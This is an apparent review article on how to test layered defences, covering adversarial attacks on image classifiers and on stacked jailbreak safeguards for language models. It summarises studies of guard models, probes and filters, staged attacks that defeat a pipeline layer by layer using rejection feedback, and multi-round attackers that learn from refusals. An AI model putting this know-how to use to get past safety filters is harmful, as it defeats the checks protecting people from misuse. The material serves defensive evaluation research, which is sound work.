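The biggest drop on CIFAR-10 after AutoAttack came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and submitted the resulting images to the real defence. These images fooled the real defence more often than images made by attacking it directly, so CrossMax was mainly hindering the search for adversarial images rather than making them harmless. Picking the third-highest score probably contributes to this, because a small change to the image can alter which layer supplies that score.

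The middle layers' correct answers were also misleading. The attacks targeted the last layer, so they weren't optimised to change what the middle layers represented. An attack on the combined answer would be optimised to change those representations too.

An earlier test could have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the network's final layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation's attack on the modified network. The attack found an adversarial example only 60% of the time.

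The remaining robustness of 11% to 14% is more than an ordinary classifier would be expected to keep at this budget, although each figure comes from only 100 images. Fort found an error in the first version of the attackers' report that had let the changes to the images grow far beyond the budget. The attackers now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

### Masking by accident and by design

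Gradient masking can happen without anyone adding a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked single classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard white-box attacks failed on three of the models even with no limit on the size of the change, so robustness could not explain the failure. Numerical instability had turned the gradients into zeros, and using a different loss solved the problem.

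A follow-up paper, *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), tested ensembles on the same task. A black-box attack called ADBA succeeded against individual models but never against any of eight ensembles of two to six models. This is encouraging, but it is only one attack, and it had no access to the models' gradients. Mahmood and colleagues consider white-box attacks realistic here because US guidelines call for vendors to publish how their scanners classify marks. They also point out that a 5% success rate could change the result of some elections, so even a few shared failures would matter.

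*CEAR* (2026) deliberately hides gradients to hinder attacks that rely on them. It adds noise to the raw scores of an ensemble's members, then uses voting to recover the lost accuracy. It also extends *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a statistical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses to search for such a change, so CEAR's certified accuracy is much better evidence of robustness than its resistance to gradient-based attacks.

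### A hard search or few shared failures

Most of these defences had looked strong because the attacks missed inputs that get past every layer. Finding those inputs only required taking more steps, using a different loss or removing one component that made the search difficult. If the layers shared few failures, a better search would find few such inputs.

Of the ensembles here, DVERGE with eight members seems the most likely to have few failures shared among its members. When Yu and colleagues summed its members' raw scores, seven attack configurations, including PGD, AutoAttack and MORA, all left accuracy between 60.5% and 61.5%. GAL's accuracy under the same rule ranged from 30.7% to 54.7%, which suggests that the weaker attacks missed many images that could have fooled it. The close agreement between attacks on DVERGE makes a large undiscovered weakness less likely, though they may all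 have missed some such images.

DVERGE's results are for a small perturbation budget of 0.01, though. At twice that budget, the MORA attack left most of the ensembles with almost no robustness on CIFAR-10. Ensemble members trained to differ may share few failures close to the original image but many slightly further away.

Combining DVERGE with adversarial training extends the protection, but adding more members to the ensemble doesn't improve robustness further. At a perturbation size of 0.03, with averaged probabilities, an ensemble of three kept 42.7% robust accuracy and an ensemble of eight kept 39.4%. The larger ensemble was more accurate on clean images, at 86.7% compared with 83.8%, so the extra members may have traded some robustness for ordinary accuracy.

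## Joint failure in layered safeguards for language models

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured joint failure in a stack of seven language-model safeguards by testing each layer separately and then attacking the whole stack. They built the stack around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training, and tried to obtain harmful answers to 100 requests, running each attack three times. They then repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. The results below are for Vicuna unless stated otherwise.

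### Three meanings of failing together

Two layers can fail together in three different senses, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measure each separately:

- **By request.** The attacker attacks each layer on its own. The layers fail together on a request if the attacker gets a harmful answer past both, even with different prompts.
- **By prompt.** Both layers receive the same prompt. They fail together if neither prevents a harmful answer to it. The two-layer formula for joint miss rates describes this case.
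- **As an assembled stack.** The attacker attacks all the layers at once and needs one prompt that gets past every one of them.

An invented example shows why none of these predicts the others. Suppose prompts P and Q make the same request. P gets past a filter but not a guard, and Q gets past the guard but not the filter. Counting by request, both layers failed, but counting by prompt, they never failed together. Neither count shows whether some other prompt, R, gets past both. If R exists, the prompt count understates the risk of joint failure, and if it doesn't, the request count overstates it. Someone who attacks the layers separately may never find R.

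### Seven layers, one of which did most of the work

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two kinds of attack, an automated search and prompts written by a language model. The table shows how often each attack succeeded when a single layer protected Vicuna, and how many of 100 harmless requests went unanswered.

| Layer | What it does | Search attack | Model-written attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
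| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | blocks unusual patterns of tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | looks for signs of harm in Vicuna's internal activity | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | does the same at an earlier stage of processing | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal priming | adds text that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
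| Perturbation vote | runs altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | uses another language model to check prompt and answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Refusal priming and the perturbation vote change what Vicuna receives, as purifiers do. The other five layers are detectors.

Five of the seven layers made no measurable difference against the search attack. The perturbation vote helped a little, and only the guard model helped a lot. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form but none of the prompts that the search attack produced, so testing it only on plain requests would have been misleading.

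### How far an attack agrees with itself

When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the layers request by request, the breach correlation φ (the ρ of the two-layer formula) was between 0.488 and 0.646 for the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard. By themselves, these correlations look like strong evidence that the layers share weaknesses.

Separate runs of the search attack against Vicuna with no safeguard correlated at φ = 0.620 on average. The two probes, the most correlated pair of layers, exceeded this baseline by only 0.026. The three estimates behind the baseline range from 0.564 to 0.658, so the difference could easily be chance.

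The layers do tend to fail together, with a correlation of about 0.6, but the experiment doesn't tie that correlation to any particular pair of layers. Much of it arises because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever layers are in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Using a different statistical model, they attributed 83% of the correlation to the difficulty of the requests.

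Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures predicts this pattern. Replacing a layer with one that uses a different mechanism may not help if the difficulty lies in the requests themselves.

Pairs that include the guard had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. The guard blocked nearly everything, so its record has little variation for another layer's record to correlate with. These low correlations therefore don't prove that the layers are diverse.

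The labels are another source of error. An automated grader classified each answer as harmful or not, and its classification changed on 4.7% of repeated calls with the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran it five times on each answer and took the majority label. The grader also refused to classify 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader classified 167 of those as breaches, so counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points per layer. They also had a person label several hundred answers, mostly ones that were difficult for the grader. With those labels, no pair without the guard exceeded the baseline.

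### Perfect correlation between two idle layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from searches against each of the seven layers and against the unprotected model, then sent all 800 to every layer to compare the layers prompt by prompt. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1.

Neither layer blocked a single prompt. Both returned Vicuna's own answer every time, so their results were perfectly correlated with each other and identical to those of the unprotected model. A tester who had not also tested the unprotected model might have concluded that the two layers shared a serious blind spot.

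| Layer | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Correlation with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.000 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.942 |
| Refusal priming | 0 | 0.645 |
| Perturbation vote | 0 | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 |

These results also help explain why, in the comparison by request, the correlations among four of the layers are near the baseline of 0.620. Those layers barely changed what the attacker faced, so attacking any of them was much like attacking Vicuna again.

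Transfer between layers needs the same caution. Excluding the guard, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the layer they were made for and 69.5% of the time against the others. In Wang and colleagues' tests on images, high transfer suggested that active purifiers let the same changes through, but most of the layers here weren't removing anything.

A layer that blocks many prompts may still add little protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but its record had a correlation of 0.965 with the unprotected model's because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of them would otherwise have succeeded, so its record had a correlation of 0.520 with the unprotected model's.

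The comparison by prompt used only one run of each search, so small differences between these correlations mean little.

### Attacking the assembled stack

To predict how often each stack would fail, Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the requests on which every layer had failed when attacked alone. They then ran the search attack on the assembled stacks.

| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best single layer |
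|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal priming | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack did better than its best layer, the perturbation vote, with a breach rate of 57% compared with 65%. Stacking therefore lowered the breach rate by about 7 percentage points, less than the 17 expected from the separate tests.

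Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between layers that separate tests can't detect, but these can't fully explain it. The likelihood and token-anomaly filters only reject prompts, so a prompt that gets past both together would also get past each one alone. The measured rate for this pair was 7 points higher than predicted. Apart from small inconsistencies in grading and in Vicuna's answers, it could not have exceeded the prediction if the separate searches had found every successful prompt, so they must have missed some.

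The randomness of the attack is enough to produce a gap of that size. Take two runs against unprotected Vicuna that each succeed on 74% of requests and have a correlation of 0.62. By the two-layer formula, both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

of the requests. Anyone using the same method would "predict" a 67% breach rate for two layers that do nothing, when the true rate is at least 74%. With six layers, the attacker has to succeed in six separate runs for a request to count, so the prediction can fall further. The results are a good reason to attack the assembled stack, but they don't establish that the layers undermined one another.

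An earlier version of the study made the opposite error. Its attack on six assembled layers found no working prompt for any of the 100 requests, although the separate tests had predicted success on 19. Alotaibi and Ahmed rightly wrote in that version that the result applied only to that particular search and did not prove that no such prompt existed, but a reader could easily have taken the failed search as evidence of a very strong stack. The current version changed both the search and the filters' thresholds, and the attack now succeeds on 57% of requests. The new thresholds explain some of the difference, since they raised the attack's success against the token-anomaly filter alone from 35% to 64%.

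### The guard under a different attack

With all seven layers in place, the search attack succeeded 7 times in 300 attempts. It succeeded 9 times against the guard alone, so the data can't show whether the other six layers helped.

The guard was much weaker against the model-written attack, which got past it 19% of the time, up from 3%. The model-written attack tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search attack. The guard tended to recognise the search attack's prompts as attempts to get around safeguards, but often classified the model-written ones as harmless.

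The ranking of the layers changed too. Refusal priming was the strongest layer under the model-written attack, which succeeded against it 7% of the time. Someone who had tested only with the search attack would have kept the guard and probably discarded refusal priming. Most layers faced far fewer attempts in the model-written test, so the lower success rates against them don't show that the model-written attack is weaker in general.

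A real attacker can try both attacks. In the combined results, at least one attack got past the guard in 64 of 300 attempts (21%). The 2% measured for the full stack comes from the search attack alone and can't be assumed to hold for an attacker who tries both.

The request-level finding was more stable. The average correlation between two runs of the model-written attack against unprotected Vicuna was 0.296, and no pair of layers without the guard had a correlation more than 0.030 above that. Request difficulty explained less of the association (48%).

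### What the extra layers cost

The seven-layer stack refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from testing the layers separately. These refusals included 23 requests that no layer had refused by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed think this happened because refusal priming and the perturbation vote change what Vicuna receives or returns, which also changes the probes' input. The stack refused 398 of 400 requests from another harmless set, chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly.

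The guard alone refused 26% of the original set. Using all seven layers instead led to 2 fewer breaches in 300 attempts, a difference well within chance, and more than tripled the refusals. On this evidence, the guard alone is the better choice for an operator facing the search attack.

Requiring several layers to agree before blocking a request would reduce false refusals but weaken the best layer. The earlier version estimated the effect by combining the layers' separate decisions. When any one layer could block a request, 1% of attacks succeeded and the stack refused 52% of harmless requests. Requiring two layers to agree cut these refusals to 30% but raised attack success to 19%, because the guard could no longer block an attack on its own.

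### What changed on Llama-2

Without any safeguard, the search attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests against Llama-2. With six layers it succeeded on 6.3%, compared with 1.3% predicted from separate tests and 5.3% for refusal priming alone. With all seven layers it never succeeded in 300 attempts, but that stack also refused every harmless request. Llama-2 refused half of the harmless requests even without safeguards.

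One layer, the perturbation vote, seemed to make Llama-2 less safe. The search attack succeeded 50% of the time when it targeted the vote, more than three times its success rate against the unprotected model. Most of this difference came from the prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same prompts to unprotected Llama-2, 42% succeeded, compared with 53% through the vote. The remaining gap could be chance, but the layer could plausibly do harm. If altering a prompt makes Llama-2 less likely to refuse, most of the altered copies may produce harmful answers, and the vote then selects one of them. Purifiers for images carry a similar risk.

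The request-level correlations were too unstable to interpret. The three estimates of the baseline were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. From the first estimate alone, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have concluded that no pair exceeded the baseline, but that conclusion did not hold after the third run. Measuring correlation requires layers that sometimes fail, so the method works best on weak defences and is least informative about the strong ones that operators would want to use.

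Both models have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023. The tests used one set of requests, single prompts rather than conversations, and one order of layers. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to current commercial systems, but the same ways of misreading a correlation could affect a test of any system.

### Attacks designed for the whole pipeline

Combinations of safeguards often look strong against existing attacks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 safeguards against 19 published attacks and found that well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers.

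They also gave competing attacks the same number of attempts, because an attack allowed more tries can appear stronger for that reason alone. When sent plain harmful requests with no attack, Vicuna gave at least one harmful answer to 58% of them within 5 tries and to 98% within 80. The rate for the newer GPT-4o rose only from 7% to 11%.

But published attacks aren't designed for the particular stack they are tested on. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using a pipeline with a filter for requests, a model trained to refuse harmful ones, and a filter for answers. On a set of requests about catastrophic misuse, existing attacks succeeded 0% of the time, while an attack designed to defeat the pipeline in stages succeeded 71% of the time.

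The staged attack did worse than the best existing attack when there were no filters. Its advantage came entirely from getting past the filters, so an attack's success against an unprotected model is a poor predictor of its success against layered safeguards.

In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), an earlier summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues explain that the 71% depends on the attacker knowing which layer blocked each failed attempt, which some systems reveal. This information can greatly reduce the effort required. Suppose each of two layers independently lets through 1 candidate in 100. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs about 10,000 tries on average. One who can solve each layer separately and then combine the two solutions needs about 200, because the layers' difficulties add instead of multiplying.

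McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise operators to make all rejections look the same, including in format and timing. They also recommend keeping the models used as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones, since attackers can practise on a public copy.

Hiding which part of a pipeline rejected an input won't stop every attack. McKenzie and colleagues developed the attack on one pipeline and then used it on another they had no access to, where it still succeeded 33% of the time. Attacks developed on public purifiers can transfer to private ones in the same way, but here the attack transferred between whole pipelines.

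The test favoured the defence by allowing the filters to reject 15% of harmless requests, far more than most operators would accept. But the pipeline was probably weaker than commercial ones, with smaller models and less specialised training for the filters. The requests were all in English and concerned weapons. The 71% result is good evidence that a stack can fail badly after passing the usual tests, but it is not an estimate of how often any commercial product would fail.

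Nasr and colleagues successfully attacked individual safeguards, which removes the main reason for trusting the miss rates reported for each layer. Their results do not show how often a good combination of layers would fail. STACK is more informative on that question, although it tested far fewer defences.

### Layers that make different mistakes

Some combinations seem to benefit from using different mechanisms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) paired a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4's internal activity with a small separate model that classifies the exchange. On attempts to get around the safeguards, the probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The pair also performed better than a combination of classifiers that used more compute. A two-stage system with a probe and the small classifier could be more robust than that classifier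 alone while using about a hundredth of the compute.

This result contrasts with that of the probes around Vicuna, which blocked none of the search attack's prompts. It shows that a working probe can add something a second classifier doesn't, but like any such correlation, it holds only for the attacks tested.

In Yang's tests, which did not include an adaptive attacker, the rule-based filter also barely correlated with the language-model judges, whereas the median correlation between pairs of judges was 0.43.

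### Later defences that weaken earlier ones

Developers also add defences by changing the model itself, and a defence added this way can damage an earlier one. In *Defenses at Odds*, Xiangtao Meng and colleagues (2026) applied pairs of training or editing methods to six open models, one method after the other. Each method aimed to reduce harmful answers, leaked private data or social stereotypes, and the two methods in a pair had different aims.

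In 57 of 144 cases, the later defence worked as intended but weakened the protection from the earlier one. Some of these losses were tiny, but in 31 of the 57, the later defence undid more than a tenth of the earlier one's improvement.

The clearest pattern was that adversarial training for safety, when it followed a defence against stereotypes, undid between 19% and 72% of the earlier improvement in all twelve cases. Most other pairs of defences were less predictable. Removing private data after safety training undid 31% of the safety improvement in a small Llama model, but applying the same two methods in the opposite order slightly improved privacy. Another method for removing data undid 70% of the safety improvement in one Gemma model but increased it in a larger one.

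Meng and colleagues ran each case only once, so a repeat could give a different count. Their defences also change the model's parameters. Adding a filter that can only reject leaves the other layers as they were, but retraining the model changes a layer that the rest of the stack may depend on. An operator who retrains the model inside a tested stack can't assume that the old test results still apply.

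## How to test a layered defence

Suppose a company protects its image classifier with a detector that scores the raw image and a diffusion purifier that cleans each image the detector accepts. Attacking each layer separately may fail to find images that get past both, and so may a weak attack on the whole stack.

### Decisions before the first attack

The tester should first write down what the attacker knows, how far they may change an image, and how many tries they get. In this example, the attacker knows everything about the stack except the purifier's random numbers, may change each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, and submits each finished image once. Carlini and colleagues point out that without such a statement, nobody can disprove a claim of robustness. The statement also protects the defender, since an attack that needs changes of 16/255 does not refute a claim about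 8/255.

Next, the tester runs, say, 2,000 harmless images through the detector and sets the detector's threshold, τ, so that 100 of them score above τ, a false-positive rate of 5%. These images should be separate from those in the attacks, and τ should then stay fixed.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting how results change as the detector's threshold moves. An informed attacker aims just below the current threshold, so each point on the curve needs a new attack. Re-scoring one set of attacked images at stricter thresholds would make the detector look better than it is.

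### Six tests in order

1. **No defence.** Attack the classifier alone. If this doesn't succeed almost every time on an ordinary classifier, the attack code is probably faulty.
2. **Each layer alone.** Attack the detector with the classifier, then the purifier with the classifier, using an attack designed for each.
3. **Every layer on every set of images.** Send the images from each attack to all the systems, including the undefended classifier, which serves as the control.
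4. **The assembled stack.** Attack all the layers at once, from the raw image to the final label.
5. **The stack with each layer removed.** Find out what each layer adds to the rest.
6. **A public surrogate.** Optimise the attack on a similar public stack and submit the images unchanged, without sending the target any test queries.

Testing the purifier requires exact gradients or close approximations. Wang and colleagues explain that BPDA's simplest substitute suits filters and JPEG compression because they barely alter a clean image, but doesn't suit diffusion purifiers, which alter it considerably.

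With only two protective layers, removing one leaves a system that the tester already attacked in the second test, so the fifth test can reuse those results and add the images that beat the full stack. With three or more layers, the fifth test requires new searches, and it may reveal a layer that causes false alarms without adding protection.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. The tester starts with 1,000 images that the undefended classifier labels correctly. For each attack, the tester makes one altered copy of every image. Each cell gives the number of copies that a system accepts and mislabels when each copy is submitted once.

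| Images optimised against | Classifier alone | Detector and classifier | Purifier and classifier | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (unaltered images) | 0 | 0 | 40 | 38 |
| classifier alone | 1,000 | 60 | 90 | 7 |
| detector and classifier | 950 | 900 | 130 | 110 |
| purifier and classifier | 700 | 140 | 620 | 95 |
| full stack | 540 | 500 | 440 | 410 |
| public surrogate stack | 600 | 350 | 330 | 180 |

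The most important result is that an informed attacker beats the full stack on 410 images, or 41% of the sample, with a margin of error of about three points either way. The stack gets 38 unaltered images wrong, so the attack caused at least 372 of the errors. The detector also rejects about 50 of the unaltered images.

In the row for images optimised against the classifier alone, the detector misses 60 images, the purifier fails on 90, and both fail on 7. If the failures were independent, both would be expected to fail on 5.4 images, and the breach correlation is only about 0.02. A tester who used only these images would have reported two nearly independent layers and a breach rate of 0.7%.

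Replaying the attacks on single layers also misses most breaches of the stack, finding at most 110. The other 300 or more appear only when the search targets both layers together.

The stack still does better than either layer alone. The purifier alone lets through 620 attacks. Adding the detector stops about a third of those, but it also rejects 5% of harmless images. If the stack had let through 600 attacks, the detector would hardly have been worth its false alarms.

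The table also contains a check on the attacks. The detector can only reject, so every image that beats the stack must beat the purifier alone as well. Suppose 25 of the 440 successes against the purifier in the full-stack row come from originals on which the purifier's own attack had failed. The purifier's true figure is then at least 645, not 620. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting in this way, image by image:

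share of images lost = average over images of (1 if any attack succeeds, otherwise 0).

If one attack breaks 30% of images and another breaks 25%, an attacker who can try both may break from 30% to 55%. Reporting only the better attack's success rate would leave out any images that only the other attack breaks.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

An attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed on every image, because the attacker could replace the image with an ordinary photograph of something else that the detector accepts and the stack labels correctly. If the attack fails on any image, its search is flawed. Some robustness claims can be refuted without running an attack. On MNIST, at least half of the digits lie within a Euclidean distance of 9 of a real digit with a different label, so no defence can be robust much beyond that distance.

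More steps should not reduce success, provided that the attack keeps the best image it finds. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps. If success rises, the first search stopped too early. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries. Few attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so it is hard to justify a short search as realistic.

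Transferred attacks, attacks without gradients and random noise should not beat a direct attack, because an attacker with full access could use any of them too. *Ensemble everything everywhere* failed this check when Zhang and colleagues attacked it.

The tester can also examine the loss surface directly by computing the loss at a grid of points in a plane through one image. One axis of the plane points towards a known adversarial example, and the other is a random direction at right angles to it. Zhang and colleagues found a surface covered in spikes, where following the gradient was nearly hopeless. Fixing the defence's random numbers made the surface much smoother. Averaging over many random runs also made it usable, although small spikes remained.

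Carlini and colleagues suggest a related test for randomised defences, in which the evaluator fixes the random numbers and attacks again. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness stopped it, and the attack is probably broken.

A smooth surface doesn't help if it leads to the wrong place. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss *consistent* if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found that many evaluations used losses without this property. Let m be the highest wrong score minus the right score after purification, so that a positive m means a wrong label. With τ = 0.5, compare two candidate images:

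| Image | m | Detector's score d | m − d | smaller of m and τ − d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.9 | 5.1 | −0.4 | rejected |
| B | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | breach |

A perfect search for the highest m − d would choose image A and fail. The attacker should instead maximise the smaller of m and τ − d, which is positive only when the label is wrong and the detector accepts the image. That search would choose B. Like selective descent, it works on the goal that is further from success, though the tester may have to rescale the two parts.

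### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, introduced the test that later exposed the weak evaluation of *Ensemble everything everywhere*. It plants an adversarial example near each image and checks whether the attack finds it:

1. Sample many points well inside the perturbation budget around an image, and at least one point on its edge.
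2. Keep the whole network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to give the inner points one label and the edge points another.
3. Run the original attack from the original image. Every edge point is a successful attack by construction, so a good search should find a success nearly every time.
4. Make about as many random guesses as the attack made queries. If guessing works almost as well, the test is too easy to be informative.

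Attacks had to succeed at least 95% of the time to pass the test, and eleven of thirteen published evaluations fell short. One attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected a coding error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, it succeeded every time, and the real defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples pass the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may still do well, because the detector may rarely reject anything in the modified task. In the inverted version, the planted examples trigger the detector, and the attack must find an example that triggers it. Passing both versions indicates that the attack takes the detector into account.

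The original evaluation of one detector scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues then wrote a new attack that fooled the classifier while imitating the internal features of a harmless image. The new attack scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

For the example stack, the purifier would have to stay in place during the test, and each planted image would have to keep its wrong label under most of the purifier's random draws. A flawed evaluation can still pass the test, as two of the thirteen did, one of them because its authors had aimed a working attack at the wrong label.

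### Random defences and repeated tries

A test overstates an attack's strength if it stops the first time the purifier fails by chance, as Du and colleagues warned. Suppose an altered image has a 2% chance of getting through each time it is submitted. If the tester submits it 100 times during the search, the chance that it gets through at least once is about 87%.

The tester should therefore save the finished images and submit them again with fresh random numbers. One submission tests the defence against an attacker who gets one try. For an attacker who can retry, the tester should submit each image, say, ten times and count a single success, as in DiffHammer's test. In the invented example, the stack might fail on 410 images at the first submission and on 580 at least once in ten submissions.

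If the operator blocks an account after three rejections, the test should stop counting there too.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to handle randomness. Räber and colleagues found that one diffusion purifier returned visibly different pictures for the same input, so the system sometimes mislabelled images it otherwise got right. They put its worst-case accuracy at 14.1% after 100 PGD steps. Evaluators who report such a figure should also state how they count images whose labels vary between runs.

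The attack has its own random choices, such as where the search begins. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten starting points works well. The tester can fairly keep the best result, because an attacker with a copy of the stack can try every starting point in private. Repeating the whole evaluation shows how much the final figure varies. Zhang and colleagues ran each test ten times and reported the spread, which was about two and a half points for their strongest PGD attack on CIFAR-10.

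### What the standard tools cover

*AutoAttack* needs no settings from the tester. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks and fixed their parameters in advance:

- Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One of them uses a loss that stays the same if all the classifier's scores are multiplied by a constant, because very large scores can round the usual gradient to zero.
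- *FAB* looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- *Square Attack* makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in nearly every case, and more than ten points lower for 13 models. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences but say it is not the ultimate attack.

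AutoAttack was built for classifiers that never reject an input. It counts any incorrect label as a success, so a tester who represents rejection as an extra class must exclude rejections from that count. It also evaluates each image on a single run, and Buntender's *AutoAttackFix* identifies this as one reason AutoAttack underperforms on randomised defences.

Three of the four attacks rely on gradients, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that black-box attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles. A layered defence with a rounding step and a random layer might therefore survive all four attacks without being robust.

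Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers that uses AutoAttack. They admit only models that have usable gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation when classifying an image. They argue that defences outside these limits often just make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard test measures them reliably. JPEG compression breaks the first rule and DiffPure breaks the second, so most purifiers a designer might put in a stack are ineligible.

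RobustBench also flags a result as suspicious if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. One model with a reported accuracy of 52.4% triggered this warning when its accuracy fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack. Restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered the model's accuracy to 7.4%.

The 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues covers more kinds of defence because it explains how to design an attack instead of supplying one. For combined defences, it recommends attacking versions with components removed and explaining why the components help each other. It also warns against treating its checklist as a recipe, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences fail some of them.

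Tramèr and colleagues later added to that guidance, recommending that attacks be as simple as possible so that failures are easier to diagnose. They found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they targeted, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

### Automating the attacks

AI agents have since automated part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can break published defences without help. They searched 612,495 papers, identified 211 suitably varied defences with public code, and got those from 46 papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 easier implementations from a self-study course, in which known defences had been rewritten to be simple to read.

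An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. A program then measures the defence's accuracy on the altered images. The attack succeeds if accuracy falls below half its normal level.

The agent first gets the defence to run, then makes it differentiable, takes a single gradient step to check that the direction is useful, and finally builds a full attack with many steps. The first results came out in March 2025, and Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the conference version that July.

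| Attacker | Research code broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4, July | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents, July | 37% | 87% |

When an AI agent fails to break a defence, the failure is usually weak evidence that the defence is robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run and made 22 differentiable. It completed a working single attack step on 13 and a full attack on 11. In 29 of its 40 failures, it never obtained gradients. No agent in the March tests broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow.

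In the March tests, attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, a company can afford to add an agent to its own tests, and an attacker can afford to use one too. The scores date from mid-2025, so current agents probably do better. A defence that withstands an agent's attack still needs testing by an expert, especially if it is part of a stack, where a purifier can make gradients hard to get.

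### Attackers who learn from each refusal

A fixed set of attacks also misses what an attacker can learn from the defender's answers. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026, presented at ICML) measures this with a benchmark of 21 tasks, such as protecting a password or assessing a research paper fairly. One language model attacks for up to 15 rounds and remembers earlier rounds, while the defending model starts afresh each round.

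| Defender | Attack success in the first round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The ICML abstract gives slightly different figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Success was still rising at the fifteenth round, so these figures depend on when the test stopped.

On three tasks, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and in none of 36 when they couldn't. Calculations that treat each attempt as an independent guess can therefore underestimate an attacker who learns.

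Attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 battles when defenders did not remember the conversation, and in 17 when they did. Against defenders with memory, attacks succeeded in 8 battles when the attacker received instructions written for that kind of defender. An informed attacker can choose whichever instructions work better, so 17 of 54 is the more cautious estimate of how often attacks succeed against a defender with memory.

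Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks. The attacks worked again on the same model 67.2% of the time, but on the other two only 11.8%. Replaying old attacks is therefore useful for checking that a repair still works, but it can make a new defence look much safer than it is.

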